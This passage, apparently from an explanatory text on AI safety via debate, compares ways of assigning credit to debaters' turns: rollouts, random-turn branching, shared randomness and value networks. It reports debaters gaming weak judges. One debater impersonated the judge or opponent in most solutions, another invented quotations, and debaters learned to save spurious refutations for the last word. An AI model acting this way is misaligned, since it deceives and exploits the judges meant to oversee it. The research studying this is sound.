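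One of their examples is close to Bob's question. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words. A polished program built on wrong assumptions scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but a response that first asked what the user wanted scored much higher when the reward took the next two or three turns into account. However, the simulated user, unlike an opponent, had no reason to make the question fail, and part of the reward came from comparing the result with a known answer.

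### Searching a small game to the end

Irving and colleagues used rollouts in their 2018 toy experiment, where two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. They chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search instead of training the players. The search played 10,000 rollouts per move, spending most of them on the moves that had done best so far. Each rollout ended at the last pixel, where the classifier compared the two claimed digits. Trying every sequence of pixels would have been infeasible, because a digit with 100 bright pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six.

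| Pixels revealed | Classifier's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change digit | Honest player wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The player who moves second, and therefore last, has an advantage. With six pixels and a liar who can change which digit it claims, the honest player wins 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the pixel just revealed. The gap is smaller when the liar has to commit to a digit, with the honest player winning 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

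Searching to the end also can't make up for a gap in the rules. Most of the successful lies concerned the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could never show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The search could consult the classifier freely on every test image, so it represents debaters who have already mastered the game. It doesn't show whether training would produce debaters that good.

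### Branching every speech

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models on credit from rollouts. Their debates followed the Khan study's format, with a short story the judge couldn't read, but had two rounds instead of three. The debater was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they fine-tuned on human judgments, partly to make its stated confidence match how often it was right.

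In each training debate, one debater writes two speeches instead of one whenever its turn comes. Its two openings create two versions of the debate, and its two closing speeches in each version create four finished transcripts. The judge then scores each transcript by how confident it is in that debater's answer. A closing speech gets the score of its transcript, and an opening gets the average score of the two transcripts that contain it.

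For example, suppose the transcripts with the first opening end at 0.8 and 0.4, and those with the second end at 0.5 and 0.3. The openings then score 0.6 and 0.4. Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on such pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer one text over another. The gap in scores sets how strong the preference should be:

target probability of preferring speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂))),

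where C₁ and C₂ are the two scores. The openings in the example give a target of 0.80, while a gap of only 0.02 gives 0.53, which teaches the model almost nothing. Models trained on these graded preferences beat models trained only on which speech had scored higher.

Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. In a tournament between versions of the model, the estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it, and the final version beat the starting one in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy.

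Refutation hardly affected the verdicts, though. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases, each written without access to the other. When Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for single-round debates, where neither side could reply, the judge did as well as with two rounds.

This limits what the experiment can show about credit assignment. If replies hardly move the judge, an opening that persuades the judge at first will usually still persuade them at the end, so a per-turn reward might have led to much the same training, but Arnesen and colleagues didn't try one.

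### Training one random turn at a time

Kenton and colleagues branch at only one turn per debate. For each problem, the program picks a turn at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several responses at the chosen turn. The program plays the rest of the debate once from each response and collects a verdict, and only the responses at the chosen turn train the model.

In their two-turn version, about half of each batch trains Alice and the rest trains Bob. Bob speaks last, so the judge's reaction to his turn is already the final verdict. The rollouts matter only for Alice, whose solution gets its reward after Bob has attacked it.

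Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, had used nearly the same design for conversations with a simulated user, with the model writing two responses at the random turn. They point out that the difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the responses, so it is right on average even if each pair is noisy. Returning to an earlier turn is also easy with text, because the program only has to feed the model the same transcript again. They have the current model write the earlier turns too, since a model trained on old transcripts learns to continue conversations it would no longer produce. On long conversations, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way outperformed one with 70 billion parameters.

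Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on problems similar to those in a mathematics competition for American school students. They kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed.

| Who trains | Where Alice's reward comes from | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob | Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
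| Alice alone | Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge reward and training on the correct answers. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without Bob, accuracy declined as Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The comparison pools three runs without Bob and four with him, but the result for training on the correct answers comes from a single run.

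They also pitted each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both players improved at first and seemed to level off by about 40% of the way through training. The results showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies, though comparing versions so close together could miss a slow cycle.

In Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, verdicts tracked the truth best and Alice was most accurate when the debate included a rebuttal. A critique alone ranked second on both measures, and no debate ranked last. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge with only a critique.

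But Bob kept inventing quotations from Alice's solution even when she had a turn to expose them. The credit for his critiques depended on what the judge decided after hearing her answer, so it took that answer into account. If invented quotations still won him votes on average, accurate credit would reinforce them.

None of these runs assigned credit in any other way, so they don't show how much the random-turn method contributed to the results.

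### What rollouts cost

If the program samples eight alternatives at one random turn of a four-turn debate, it generates 32 statements when it branches at turn 1 and 11 when it branches at turn 4. The average across all four turns is 21.5 statements for every eight that the model learns from. Sampling eight alternatives at every turn would take 4,680 statements, which is why the tree search by Arcadia Alignment needed so much computation. If the judge votes eight times on each ending, the random-turn method also needs 64 judgments per problem.

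A single rollout is weak evidence, because the same reply can win or lose depending on what Alice says next. Suppose the judge only declares a winner, and the designer wants the gap between two replies' win rates to be twice its standard error. It then takes about six rollouts of each reply to distinguish win rates of 80% and 30%, and about 200 of each to distinguish 55% and 45%.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, reduce this noise by using the same random numbers in the rollouts they compare. A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to every candidate word's score and taking the highest total. Their program changes one decision and reuses the original random numbers for everything that follows. If the decision made little difference, the two continuations come out almost the same and tie, whereas independent continuations could differ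 by chance. Under favourable conditions, the number of pairs needed to detect a difference of Δ then grows with 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ².

The test used agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Sharing the luck reduced the proportion of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The next table shows the results for a three-billion-parameter model.

| How the training assigns credit | Questions answered correctly | Text generated, relative to the first row |
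|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole attempt | 37.4% | 1.0 |
| Two methods that grow a tree of attempts with shared beginnings | 40.5% and 41.0% | 1.0 |
| Independent rollouts from each step | 40.8% | 3.2 |
| Paired rollouts with shared luck | 42.7% | 1.7 |

The low noise depends on being able to repeat everything that follows the decision. The search tool and the answer checker always gave the same output for the same input. In a debate, Alice and the judge respond after Bob's statement, so the program would have to reuse their random numbers too, which it can't do with a human judge. Reusing random numbers would also help less when Bob's alternatives are very different, because Alice's answers would then differ anyway.

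Choosing the turn at random may waste effort as well. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions to reasoning problems and sampled new continuations from an earlier step. Restarting from a random step worked about as well as ordinary training. Restarting from where the model located its first error generally worked better, and on programming problems the model learned two to three times faster. These gains came even though about half of the model's guesses were too late and left the error in place.

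This would help debates less, because those programming solutions averaged about 17 steps and a debate has only a few turns. The loser of a debate may also have made no error, because the judge can be wrong. Samanta and colleagues used only problems with checkable answers and left multi-turn dialogue to future work.

### Who plays the rollouts

The final values in the bridge example depend on how well Alice and Bob currently debate. Suppose Alice hasn't learned to answer the attack on the engineer, and Bob hasn't learned to use her answer about the load. The attack might then stay at 0.7 until the end, and the question might finish at 0.25. The program would still reinforce the attack, even though it measured both values correctly.

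This may correct itself as Alice learns to answer the attack. The question will probably take longer to gain value, because Bob first has to learn the follow-up, which he can practise only in debates where he has asked the question. Playing the rollouts against several saved versions of Alice would make the credit depend less on one version's weaknesses, but it would take more compute.

Zhang makes the general point that a statement has no single correct amount of credit, because the amount depends on which alternatives one compares it with and on who continues the debate afterwards. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, only seven proposed methods for cases where one agent's action changes what another agent does, which happens at every turn of a debate.

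Each reply is credited relative to its group, so it matters which alternatives Bob samples. If he never samples the question about the load, the other three replies average about 0.27. Training then reinforces the remarks about collapsed bridges and the old inspection, although Bob loses with either one.

Better credit assignment doesn't remove the last-word advantage either, and can make it easier to learn. In an earlier example, Bob's spurious refutation was worth 0.42 if he used it at once and 0.90 if he saved it for a turn that Alice couldn't answer. Rollouts from turn 2 would show this difference whenever Bob went on to use the refutation last, and training would then teach him to wait. Wells and colleagues trained a critic on final verdicts alone, and it still learned to hold back its attack. To discourage this, a designer has to change the rules of the debate or improve the judge.

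### Predicting the verdict instead of playing on

A program can avoid most rollouts by using a *value network*, a second model that reads an unfinished debate and predicts the final verdict. It learns from finished debates. For each position s in a debate, training adjusts its prediction V(s) to reduce

(V(s) − G)²,

where G is the verdict that the debate eventually reached. The program can then score each of Bob's four replies with a single prediction. The forecaster in Hubinger's market making has a similar job.

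Errors in these predictions can bring back short-sighted choices. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted average, with weight λ on the judge's immediate opinion and 1 − λ on the correct final value. The attack on the engineer then scores 0.2 + 0.5λ and the question about the load scores 0.8 − 0.4λ, so the attack scores higher when λ is above two thirds. If the correct final values were 0.50 for the attack and 0.55 for the question, the attack would score higher once λ exceeded about 0.14. A network that starts as a copy of the judge model may well be biased towards the judge's immediate opinion in this way.

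Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the accuracy of value networks used to train language models on mathematics. They compared the network's predictions with nearly exact values, which they computed from 256 rollouts at each step of a solution. The network often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to good ones. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

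The problem had not shown up in a standard check, because the network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results. A network can achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't rank the steps within a problem. In a debate, a network could similarly learn which questions Alice tends to win without learning which reply Bob should choose.

Replacing the value network with nine rollouts per step gave higher accuracy. For a seven-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long, but the model matched the value network's best result in about two thirds of the time. For a smaller model, rounds took up to five times as long, but it matched that result in a third of the time. One or three rollouts per step also worked, but less well. But these rollouts needed only one model and an answer checker. A debate rollout needs two debaters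 and a judge, so replacing the value network may not save time in debate training.

Other methods try to reduce the compute that value networks need or make their estimates more detailed. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small network, built from the early layers of a pretrained model, to estimate the value of each turn and of the words within it. It reports better results for multi-turn agents.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a compromise called MT-GRPO. Early turns get credit partly from feedback on the turn itself, such as the quality of a search, and partly from the final outcome. In a debate, the turn-level feedback would be the judge's immediate reaction. If the program added that reaction to the final value with weight w, the question about the load would still score higher than the attack for any w below 2. With the closer final values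 of 0.50 and 0.55, it would score higher only for w below about 0.17.

Zhang argues that predictions from value networks and judges are only stand-ins for credit until someone checks them against real continuations. A debate designer could sample positions, play many rollouts from several alternative statements in each, and see whether the network ranks the statements in the same order as the rollout results. The designer would have to repeat the check during training, because debaters learn to make statements that the network overrates. The check takes the most work with human judges, because a person has to read a whole debate for every rollout, and this is also the setting where a value network would reduce the work most.
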